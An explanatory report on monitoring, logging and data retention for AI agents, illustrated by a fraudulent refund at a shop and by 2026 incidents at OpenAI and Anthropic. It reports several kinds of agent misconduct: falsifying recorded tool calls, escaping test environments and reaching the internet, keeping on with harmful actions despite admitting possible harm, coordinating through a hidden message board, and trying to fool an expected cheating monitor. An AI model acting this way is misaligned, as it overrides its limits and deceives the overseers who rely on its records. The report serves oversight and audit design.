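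New information seems to help more than another opinion on the same material. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about the environment it was protecting. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over all the attacks, old and new, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The shop's supervisor likewise improves on the software by phoning the customer for new information.

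### Whether to trust visible reasoning

OpenAI's monitors read the agent's reasoning, while auto mode leaves it out, and there are arguments for both choices. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. A plan to take someone's password may be clear in the reasoning long before any tool call looks odd. However, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that this advantage is fragile and could disappear if training changes or scale increases further.

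Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that visible reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's actual goals, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to lie in their reasoning.

Good intentions may not be enough to prevent mistakes. Anthropic also tries not to train on its models' reasoning, because rewarding or punishing it could teach a model to hide what it is doing. But it found that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so. In April 2026 it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to fix this.

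A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when nothing suggests that the model planned to deceive it. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed a serious incident because the model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion.

A record of tool calls is unreliable evidence if the agent can alter it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's July incident learned to falsify their recorded tool calls, so that the transcripts no longer matched what they had done. A monitor can read such a transcript correctly and still miss what the agent did. It therefore needs at least one record outside the agent's control, such as network logs that the agent can't write to.

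It makes sense to use both kinds of monitor and keep them separate. A monitor that checks only actions can stop a model that hides its intentions if the action itself breaks a rule. One that reads the model's reasoning may detect a harmful purpose behind an ordinary-looking command. Trębacz and colleagues say auto-review isn't meant to protect against a model that schemes, because such a model could make its request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which auto-review doesn't check.

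### Alerts that nobody owns

An accurate alert can still fail if the person who receives it doesn't think it is their responsibility. OpenAI concedes in its report on the July incident that agents can behave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so a response may need several specialist teams. The company plans to specify which signals require escalation and who is responsible for each kind of concern.

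Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that works. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that human reviewers escalate and the time between an attack and its detection. Anthropic found that its own staff dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. Both figures would reveal this failure, which can occur even when a monitor's catch rate is high.

The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its reviewer flags the 4,800-euro refund at three in the morning and e-mails the fraud team's shared inbox, everyone can reasonably assume that a colleague has seen it. The alert needs to go to one named person on each shift, who can hold the payment without asking a manager. If that person doesn't answer, the refund should wait until somebody does.

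## The case for recording less

The provider's filter, the shop's gate, its supervisor and its automated reviewer all work better when they have more of the conversation. But the conversation also contains a lot that has nothing to do with fraud. Suppose the 4,800 euros paid for an adjustable bed, and the customer explains that an operation has left them unable to use it. A full transcript stores that medical detail beside the customer's address and bank account. The detail may be stored several times, because the shop's software resends earlier messages to the model with each new prompt.

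If a file that the agent reads with its tools contains a password or an access key, a full log copies that too. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists logging such secrets among common mistakes. Anyone who stole the log would get the customers' details and possibly a way into the shop's systems.

The log also records staff. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* notes that a log with an approver's name, but not the time they spent on the screen, can prove that they approved but not that they looked. But recording that time gives the shop's managers a minute-by-minute account of the supervisor's day. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default retention period of six years for transcripts of work sessions on users' own machines that employers can retrieve through the company's Compliance API.

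Some customers would rather go without a leading model than let its provider keep their text. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the foundation's private questions. Many businesses also stayed away.

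### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turns these worries into legal duties. Under purpose limitation, the shop must collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways that are incompatible with them, so it can't simply use a log kept to investigate fraud to rank supervisors. Data minimisation restricts the shop to the data it needs for its purpose, and it would be hard to argue that this includes a customer's operation. Under storage limitation, the shop may not keep data that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires, even if the data might be useful one day. Regulators can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these principles.

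Data protection law allows the shop to keep logs for a legitimate purpose, such as preventing fraud or complying with a law that requires them, as the EU's AI Act will for some high-risk systems from December 2027. But minimisation requires the shop to decide what is necessary when it collects the data, and an investigator often learns which details mattered only after something has gone wrong. The shop must also keep logs for the minimum period set by any logging law, but no longer than storage limitation allows. It can do both if it knows what each field in the log is for, which is much easier for "amount" and "approver" than for a page of free text.

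### The New York Times orders

A deletion schedule protects customers only until a court suspends it. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where users had asked for deletion or had a legal right to it (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

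The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most customers of the API, the interface other software uses to call the models. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the exceptions as the Enterprise and Edu plans and API customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI had no text to preserve from the zero-retention customers.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. It still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the output of certain agreed accounts.

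The publishers first asked to read 1.4 billion chats, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered the company to produce 20 million, with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI had drawn them at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and API customers. The sample ends six months before the preservation order, so most of those chats were probably available because OpenAI had kept them routinely.

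Wang refused to reconsider on 2 December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations involving the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected the offer, so the order also covered people whose chats were unrelated to the dispute. OpenAI complied. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it had a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

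The users have some protection. The publishers' lawyers work under a court order that restricts what they may do with the chats, and OpenAI says its access controls are designed to stop them copying irrelevant material. Removing names is less reliable, because someone who describes their job, town and illness may be recognisable without their name.

*Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) describes an earlier ruling in which Wang refused to make the Times produce records of its own staff's AI use. The records were not relevant to the central issue, and checking more than 80,000 entries for legally privileged material would have taken over 1,300 hours, or about a minute per entry. At that pace, people would need roughly 325,000 hours to check 20 million chats, so OpenAI must have left nearly all of the de-identification to software.

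ComplexDiscovery notes that two other US rulings in 2026, *Heppner* and *Warner*, reached opposite results a week apart in disputes over AI use and legal privilege. In cases against Anthropic and Shell, courts treated prompts as material they could order a party to produce, though the Shell order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. According to ComplexDiscovery, no order had directly tested whether an agent's log is authentic by the end of August.

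Chats can also become public. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT conversations, apart from those about weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had argued that the conversations should stay sealed under the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown the law applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, what people confide to a chatbot may have less protection than they expect their e-mail to have.

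### How long providers keep prompts and outputs

The periods below come from OpenAI's developer documentation and its 2025 consumer policy, and from Anthropic's developer documentation, its consumer policy and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Business use through the API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
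| Zero retention | With prior approval | By agreement, but not for Fable or Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 without special authorisation |
| Agents that run on the provider's service | Until the customer deletes the data | Until the customer deletes the transcript |
| After a safety flag | Longer if needed to prevent harm, with no stated maximum | Text for up to two years, safety scores for up to seven |
| Consumer chats | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them; up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training |

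Anthropic's developer pages state that the company doesn't keep API conversations by default, except for models that require retention, but its commercial policy allows it to keep them for 30 days. A cautious customer should plan for 30 days. Ansari reports a period of 90 days for Google's Vertex AI.

Zero retention has exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years even under a zero-retention contract. After written notice, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It may then keep flagged content and have people read it. Neither company offers zero retention for agents that run on its own service. If the shop's support agent runs there, all its transcripts remain stored until the shop deletes them.

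### Keeping less, and what each method loses

Suppose the thief gets the refund, and six months later the real customer complains that the money never arrived. The shop's accounts will show the payment, since businesses generally have to keep accounts for years. The table shows what the shop could learn about the agent's part in the payment from each kind of record, if it had kept only that kind.

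| Record | Which account, and who approved? | What did the message say? | Do other refunds fit the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript and approval log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with personal details redacted | The approver only, if the redaction spares staff | Yes, without those details | By wording |
| Metadata only | Yes | No | By account, amount and time |
| Digest of the message | No | Only if a copy turns up elsewhere | Exact copies only |
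| Text at the shop, safety signal at the provider | Yes, from the shop | Yes, from the shop | Fully within the shop; elsewhere, only patterns the provider's software detects |
| Everything deleted after 30 days, with no hold | No | No | No |
| Weekly totals | No | No | Only a rise in numbers |

Redaction works best before the log is stored, because each person who can open an unredacted log adds risk. But redaction can't be undone, and here it removes the most useful fact, the number of the new account. The shop could instead replace each account number with its own fixed code, so that five refunds to one account would still show the same code. Under the GDPR, such coded data is still personal as long as someone can link the code back to the customer.

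Metadata is the structured information around a conversation, such as the time, the tool, the amount, the policy decision and the approver. It covers most of what is needed to settle a payments dispute, but only the text can show whether an instruction hidden in a message misled the agent. If the shop starts recording text only when an investigator asks for it, it will have no text from the first theft. The shop could instead store the text and restrict who can open it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes such a system for data the company keeps for 30 days. Staff can't read the data by default, a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records every access. These restrictions guard against curious employees, but a court can still order the company to produce the stored text.

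A cryptographic digest is the kind of fingerprint that hash chains use. The shop runs the message through a fixed formula, stores the short result and deletes the message. If the customer later produces a copy, the shop can repeat the calculation and check whether the two digests match. Nobody can turn the digest back into a long message, but an attacker can recover a short one by trying every possibility. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values, which a modern graphics card can test against common formulas within seconds. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Digests are also poor for finding patterns, because the thief can change one letter for each of the forty shops and produce forty unrelated digests.

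Under split custody, the customer keeps the text and the provider receives only an alert. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced one such scheme, Private Safety Processing, in August. Software compares related requests and sends OpenAI the category and severity of any alert. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the text. Anthropic is introducing a similar option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026.

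*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* stresses that a provider's software still has to decrypt text to read it, so the company's systems may be able to read data that its employees can't. The same article found in August that neither company had addressed whether a court could obtain customers' logs in a lawsuit against the provider.

Split custody also prevents the provider from judging difficult cases. OpenAI's reviewers had to read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's words to decide whether they showed a planned attack, and a label such as "violence, high severity" would not have been enough. That kind of review can continue on consumer ChatGPT plans, which OpenAI's scheme doesn't cover. Split custody is a bigger problem if the customer is the wrongdoer, because the customer then controls the evidence.

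Another compromise is to delete text quickly unless someone places a hold on it. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance records for one to seven years. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion for one user, region or product, which would let a court order a narrower hold than the one OpenAI faced. This method depends on someone noticing the problem before the text is deleted, and the complaint about the 4,800 euros came five months too late.

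Aggregate analysis keeps only totals, such as the number of refunds each week to recently changed accounts. A sudden rise could warn a shop that thieves had found a weakness. But totals couldn't help an individual customer, and they offer little anonymity when groups are small. If one supervisor works every night shift, for example, the night-shift total describes only that supervisor's work.

### Harm that surfaces late

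Supporters of full records reply that nobody can tell in advance which conversations will matter. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting. The victims' families now accuse the company of negligence, and Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems "a central issue". If OpenAI had deleted those conversations after 30 days, the families would have to rely largely on the company's description of what ChatGPT wrote. Anthropic's check of its unfiltered contractor traffic also depended on old transcripts.

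Keeping text only after a safety flag doesn't answer this objection. The provider keeps what its monitor caught and deletes what the monitor missed, so it can't tell how often the monitor fails. Keeping a random sample of unflagged conversations for longer would give a fair estimate of the miss rate, but a sample of one in a hundred has only a 1% chance of including the 4,800-euro refund. Deletion by users creates a similar bias, since people with something to hide have more reason to delete. That was Wang's concern about the missing ChatGPT conversations.

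These are good arguments for keeping some text, but weaker ones for keeping all of it for years. The 20 million chats show the drawback, because most of the people in them gained nothing from OpenAI keeping their words. A refund desk can do without most of the text. The account, the date it changed, the policy's decision and the approver's name would settle most complaints about missing money, and the shop can keep those fields for as long as customers can bring a claim. It can delete the messages much sooner, provided a complaint or an alert automatically stops the deletion.

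How much sooner the shop can delete the messages depends on how long customers take to complain, which it can look up in its own files. If nearly all complaints about missing refunds arrive within 90 days, deleting the messages after 30 would destroy evidence the shop is likely to need. Keeping them for six years would need another justification.

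## What a record must contain to show what happened

The shop can delete a customer's messages early only if it has already recorded what an investigator will need. Supporters of the five views disagree about what that is. Those who would screen at the provider's interface want to keep the conversation. Those who would check every tool call want the exact call and the rule that allowed it, while those who rely on a supervisor want proof of the approval. Automated reviewers work best with a record of the whole run, and people who favor recording less would keep only a few fields.

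Nian and colleagues argue that once an agent can act, people must be able to account for its actions afterwards as well as prevent harm. Suppose the supervisor approved the 4,800-euro refund without phoning anyone, and the real customer now complains. An investigator would ask who requested the refund, which model and version handled it, what the model had read, what it proposed, which rule or person allowed it, and what changed. None of the five views alone would preserve all the answers.

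### From questions to fields

To show who made a request, a record must name at least the customer who wrote the message and the shop on whose behalf the agent acted. It must also include the sign-in method, because otherwise a reviewer can't distinguish the customer from someone who only has the customer's password.

A record must contain more when a task passes through a longer chain of agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To find out which agent was at fault, an investigator needs a record of each handover, including who passed authority to whom, for what and until when.

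The model needs two fields as well, because software often requests a model by a general name and receives a particular dated version. Kainan and Hershman's format has separate fields for the model requested and the model actually used. Both are optional, which is unfortunate, because the version is one of the first things to check if a provider replaces the model overnight and the agent starts proposing odd refunds. The version of the shop's own instructions matters for the same reason.

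The log should list, in order, each message and lookup result the model had read. It must also include the exact arguments of the call the model proposed.

Showing who allowed an action requires the most fields: the version of the policy, the rule that applied, the facts the rule used, the approver, and the approver's authority at that moment. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose recording every change in permission as a separate event, with the old state, the new state and the cause. An investigator could then work out what the supervisor was entitled to approve at 14:31 that day, even if the limits have changed since.

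A log needs to record a supervisor's refusals as well as blocked calls. According to a draft on decision records published through the IETF (2026), most audit software writes a record only when something happens, so a log of payments would not show a refund the supervisor rejected.

### The refund in full

With all these fields, the shop's record could look like this:

```
CASE R-20931                                             WRITTEN BY

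14:02:11  Request    customer 5518, password sign-in,    web server
                     message 88
14:02:12  Agent      refund-agent 2.3, instructions v12  gateway
          Model      requested "large",                  provider
                     used "large-2026-10-07"
          Read       message 88, order 61207,            gateway
                     customer record 5518
14:02:19  Proposed   issue_refund(61207, 4800.00,        gateway
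                     account ending 7731)
          Reason     "Item arrived damaged"              the model
          Facts      4800.00 paid, 0.00 refunded,        order database
                     account changed 6 days ago
          Decision   policy v9, amount above 1,000:      policy service
                     REQUIRE APPROVAL
14:31:40  Approval   supervisor 14, limit 5,000 euros,   approval server
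                     for this call only
          Checks     none entered                        approval server
14:31:42  Released   arguments match the approval        gateway
14:31:43  Result     payment 77120, 4800.00 to account   payment company
                     ending 7731, accepted
```

The right-hand column is as important as the rest because it shows whose account each line relies on. Where "None entered" appears beside the supervisor's checks, the investigator can ask the supervisor whether anyone phoned the customer, since someone may have called without recording it.

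The shop would store this as several entries that share a case number, because the approval arrives half an hour after the proposal and the software shouldn't alter an earlier entry.

### If only one log survives

Companies often keep these lines in different systems and delete them on different dates. The table shows what the investigator could learn if only one log were left.

| Question | Chat only | Tool call only | Payment company's log only |
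|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The customer's account, but perhaps not how they signed in | Unknown | The shop |
| Which model? | Usually unknown | Unknown, unless the call carries it | Unknown |
| What had it read? | The message, but perhaps not the lookups | Unknown | Unknown |
| What did it propose? | Whatever it told the customer | The exact order, amount and account | Only what the company received |
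| Who allowed it? | Whatever the agent claimed | Unknown | Unknown |
| What changed? | Whatever the agent claimed | Unknown, since the call may never have run | The amount, account and time |

The chat might end with the agent telling the customer that the refund is on its way, which it could write even if the payment had failed. The tool call shows exactly what the agent requested, but not whether the request was refused. The payment company's log is the best evidence that money moved, but it would look the same if an employee had entered the payment by hand, and it doesn't show whether a supervisor was involved.

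### Records that look complete

A log can also have gaps that are hard to see. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether simple checks can distinguish a sufficient record from one that only looks sufficient. It covers eight questions about a decision: who acted, on whose authority, what the agent requested and did, under which policy, on what basis, which data it touched, which versions were in force, and how well the record proves each answer.

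Solozobov generated 64 records, with one complete record and seven damaged ones in each of eight formats. Some damaged records lacked the policy or the chain of authority. In others, two fields contained different names for the person who had acted.

| Check | Records accepted | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A trace of the run exists | 56 | 48 |
| A signed ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 |
| Four kinds of document are all present | 8 | 0 |
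| A validator for that format passes | 8 | 0 |

The trace check overclaims on 75% of cases and the ledger check on 50%. Those percentages depend on the mix of cases, since a check that accepted everything would overclaim on 87.5%. The number of damaged records each check rejected is more informative. The trace check rejected only eight of the 56, and the ledger check 24. A signed entry for the 4,800 euros with the policy line missing would have passed both checks.

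The two stricter checks scored perfectly on records that Solozobov damaged by fixed rules, but real records are messier, so the checks may do worse in practice. A program that judged each of the eight answers separately also accepted only the complete records, but it classified just 56.25% of the individual answers correctly, so a deployer couldn't rely on it to find the missing field. It did worst on what the agent had requested and done, at 25%.

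The cases are synthetic and their author also wrote the labelling rules, so the benchmark can't show how common such gaps are in real companies. But it gives auditors a good reason to pick one past decision and try to answer all eight questions from the log. This takes an afternoon and reveals far more than a certificate that logs exist.

### The agent's account of itself

The model wrote one line of the refund record, "Item arrived damaged". A reviewer could easily ask the agent for more, such as why it trusted the new account, and file the answer as an explanation.

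In 2026, Anthropic relied too heavily on its models' stated beliefs to explain a set of security incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. Anthropic later withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

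The company's follow-up experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, explain the change. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

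The researchers then restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan and added evidence that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment anyway stayed at around 45%. If the model's stated belief had been driving its behaviour, the second figure should have fallen.

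Telling the model explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from following its original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its answers also depended on the audience. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers presented their question as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%.

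These experiments were limited because the reruns began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, and other models graded most of the results. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is reasonable when investigators are looking for leads, but the July reading shows the risk of relying on them alone.

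So the shop should keep the model's stated reason and label it as the model's words. If the agent wrote that the customer had confirmed the new account, the investigator would know to look for that confirmation in the shop's other systems. The shop should never use the agent's statement to fill in the field for who allowed the payment. Testing an explanation as Anthropic did also requires the exact text the model received, so a company that keeps only digests can't run that test.

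In Anthropic's incidents, records of the models' actions were more reliable than their stated beliefs, since the models never tried to hide what they had done. Models will sometimes hide their actions, as the falsified tool calls in OpenAI's July incident showed. Kainan and Hershman cite an outside review that found falsified tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### A hash chain in three entries

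Once a log has the right fields, the operator has to stop people and programs from changing them. The simplest measure is append-only storage, where software may add entries but not edit or delete them. To correct a mistake, someone adds a new entry that refers to the old one. An administrator can usually switch off the append-only protection, so many systems add a hash chain, which makes later changes detectable.

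The system that Shaw tested calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's own contents and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the entry written out in a fixed format, $h_{i-1}$ is the fingerprint before it, and ∥ means that the software joins the two. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a number of 256 binary digits. The fixed format is necessary because two programs may write the same fields in a different order, which would change the fingerprint.

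Three-digit fingerprints are enough to show how the chain works. We represent each entry by a number and start the chain from an agreed value of 123. To get each new fingerprint, we multiply the previous one by 7, add the entry's number, and keep the last three digits.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund of 4,800 euros held | 4,800 | 7 × 123 + 4,800 = 5,661 | 661 |
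| 2. Approved by supervisor 14 | 14 | 7 × 661 + 14 = 4,641 | 641 |
| 3. Paid to account ending 7731 | 7,731 | 7 × 641 + 7,731 = 12,218 | 218 |

Suppose supervisor 14 gets into the database and changes entry 2 to blame supervisor 15. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 642 instead of the stored 641, so the change is obvious. (With three digits, a forger could soon find a false entry that gives the same fingerprint. With SHA-256, nobody has enough computing power to do that.)

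But supervisor 14 could also replace the later fingerprints. The fingerprints would then be 642 for entry 2 and 225 for entry 3, and the chain would pass the auditor's check. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries still match each other.

### Outside witnesses and a separate logger

Catching these changes requires a witness outside the shop. The shop regularly sends the witness its newest fingerprint and the number of entries, and the witness signs and dates them. If the witness holds "218, three entries", neither the rewritten chain ending in 225 nor the shortened chain with two entries will match.

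Kühlewind and Birkholz use a transparency log for this, a public or shared register that can only be added to and shows every reader the same history. It returns a signed receipt for each registration. The shop can keep the customer's words private by registering only fingerprints, although each registration still reveals that something happened at that time. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using several logs where a company has to guard against one being compromised.

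The witness protects only what it has received. In the records that Shaw exported, up to several hundred of the newest events at a time had no signed checkpoint yet, and a dishonest administrator could have removed them unnoticed. More frequent checkpoints would shorten the time that new events are unprotected.

A witness can't help if the original entry is false, so the logger should be separate from the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each tool or service to record the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent says it sent. The shop would run the logger on a machine for which the agent has no password, with a signing key that the agent can't read. The design also allows a record to carry evidence of which software was running when the record was created. The design doesn't protect against a payment company that refuses to keep records, or against operators who control every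 part and collude.

### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain also can't prove that nobody left an event out. If the shop's old program sends a refund straight to the payment system, the chain will still have no missing numbers or broken links. Shaw quotes an IETF draft, which states that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record. The shop has to compare its log with something else, such as the payment company's monthly statement. If the statement lists 41 refunds and the log has 40, someone should look for the missing one.

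A deployer can partly close the gap by holding each action until its record is stored, as Shaw's decision service does. To test this rule, Shaw compared the stored records with the client's separate list of every request sent and answer received. The comparison revealed the seven lost decisions that the tamper check had missed.

The full test used 13 kinds of fault, including cut networks and a full disk. These faults led to 29,166 errors and left 1,668 requests without an answer. Every decision that a client received was in the log, but the log also held decisions for 287 of the unanswered requests. Another 4,548 decisions (3.6%) took more than two seconds to arrive, by which time the product's client software would have stopped waiting.

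An auditor therefore can't assume that a recorded "allow" means the action ran. This is why the refund record has separate lines for "Approval", "Released" and "Result", and why the "Result" line comes from the payment company.

Shaw also made 17,810 calls through the client software, some of them while parts of the system were down. No call set to fail closed ran without a recorded permission. In the looser setting, 65 calls had two entries, one for the decision and one recording that the call had run without a decision, because the client stopped waiting while the server was still processing the request. Anyone who counted refunds by counting entries would have counted those calls twice.

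Most of the slowdown comes from the chain itself. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so a customer's entries must be added one at a time. Each entry takes about 13 milliseconds, which limits a single chain to roughly 77 entries a second. Waiting for the disk takes about 2.5 of those milliseconds. Messages between the decision service and its database take up much of the rest, so the chain slows down considerably when the two machines are far apart. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, the service delivered about one decision a second while clients were sending 30 requests. An organization that wants this guarantee should keep the two machines close together.

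The results are convincing for the narrow promise Shaw tested, but the same person built the system and the checker, and everything ran on one laptop. Shaw didn't test a power failure or a dishonest administrator, and the fault runs included no requests that should have ended in an enforced refusal.

### Shared formats

If every supplier names its fields differently, an investigator who needs records from the shop, the model provider and the payment company has to translate them first. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, has conventions that give the parts of a generative AI model call common names. TinyFish's *Records nobody reads until something breaks* supports the shared vocabulary but argues that nothing in it would reveal a missing entry. It adds that a log can't show whether an action was authorised if no field for authorisation was required.

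*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a fuller format. Every entry must record the agent and its version, the type of action, the outcome, the time and the hash of the previous entry. The permitted outcomes include "denied" and "escalated", so the log can record refusals. If a crash leaves a gap, the agent must add an entry about it when it resumes. The March version has two weaknesses for an investigator. The model's name is optional, and the log stores a tool call's arguments only as a hash, so the account ending 7731 would be unreadable unless the shop kept a copy elsewhere. Shaw reports that the draft had reached its eleventh revision by November, and that it now requires an entry before any high-risk action and adds signed statements of completeness.

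Sharif's document and the others on the subject at the IETF are all individual drafts, and their requirements differ. According to Shaw, one requires the system to mark an approval as used, in durable storage, before it releases the action, while another recommends that tools which only observe should generally let the action continue if they fail. Both rules could be right, since controlling whether an action proceeds is a different job from observing it, but a buyer who asks only for "IETF-style logging" could get either.

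A working group would have to settle such differences. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session to form one. The group's main new product would be a common data model for audit records. The IETF lists the request as declined on 6 July 2026, and in November Shaw described the effort as not yet a working group.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a project, numbered 24970, on AI system logging. Suppliers are more likely to mention ISO/IEC 42001, to which Sharif maps the draft's fields. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't define a log format, so the shop can't tell from a supplier's certificate whether the supplier records the model version or the approver's name.

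## Whether warnings led to action in the 2026 incidents

A good record can show the shop where its 4,800 euros went, but a warning prevents the loss only if somebody reads it in time and holds the payment. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute ran AI agents that did unauthorised things to real people or companies, in Anthropic's case at least twice. The timelines that later became public show when somebody noticed and how they responded.

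A warning can fail at four points. Recording fails if the log omits the event or records it falsely. Coverage fails if the log is accurate but no person or program checks that part. Interpretation fails if somebody looks and draws the wrong conclusion. Authority fails if somebody sees the danger but can't stop the run, or doesn't think they are allowed to.

The four incidents are a selection. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

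### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off the filters that protect its public products to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on a closed environment to contain them. Agents in many separate runs got software packages from the same internal service.

On 12 May an agent in a training run used that service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. The technical report by OpenAI gives this sequence of warnings:

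| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The runs continued |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a scan of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the shared service | Staff opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
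| 16 July | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool reported unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the runs that day |

The stop came 54 days after the first sighting. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman who has questioned both companies, pointed out in a letter that the May sighting came more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody escalated its significance.

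The staff who handled the June alert had found the message board and seen that agents were using the shared service to reach other systems. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator rights over the service the evening before. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which may have made the alert easier to dismiss.

Few others heard what they had learned. Even after the 5 July incident, OpenAI writes, the board and its importance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". That incident began only because the agents used the service so heavily that it broke down.

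The July response was much firmer. Staff took the service offline, preserved its storage as evidence and cancelled the agents' credentials. They closed the routes they had found, but the people in charge still didn't understand what the agents had been doing with the service. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

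The agents made little effort to hide what they were doing from people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, found that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the new board. One agent's reasoning included the words "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

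Many agents tried hard to fool a program they expected to search their transcripts for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't using such a program. The company did have monitors that read models' reasoning, but it used them mainly on its staff's coding agents, not on research runs like these.

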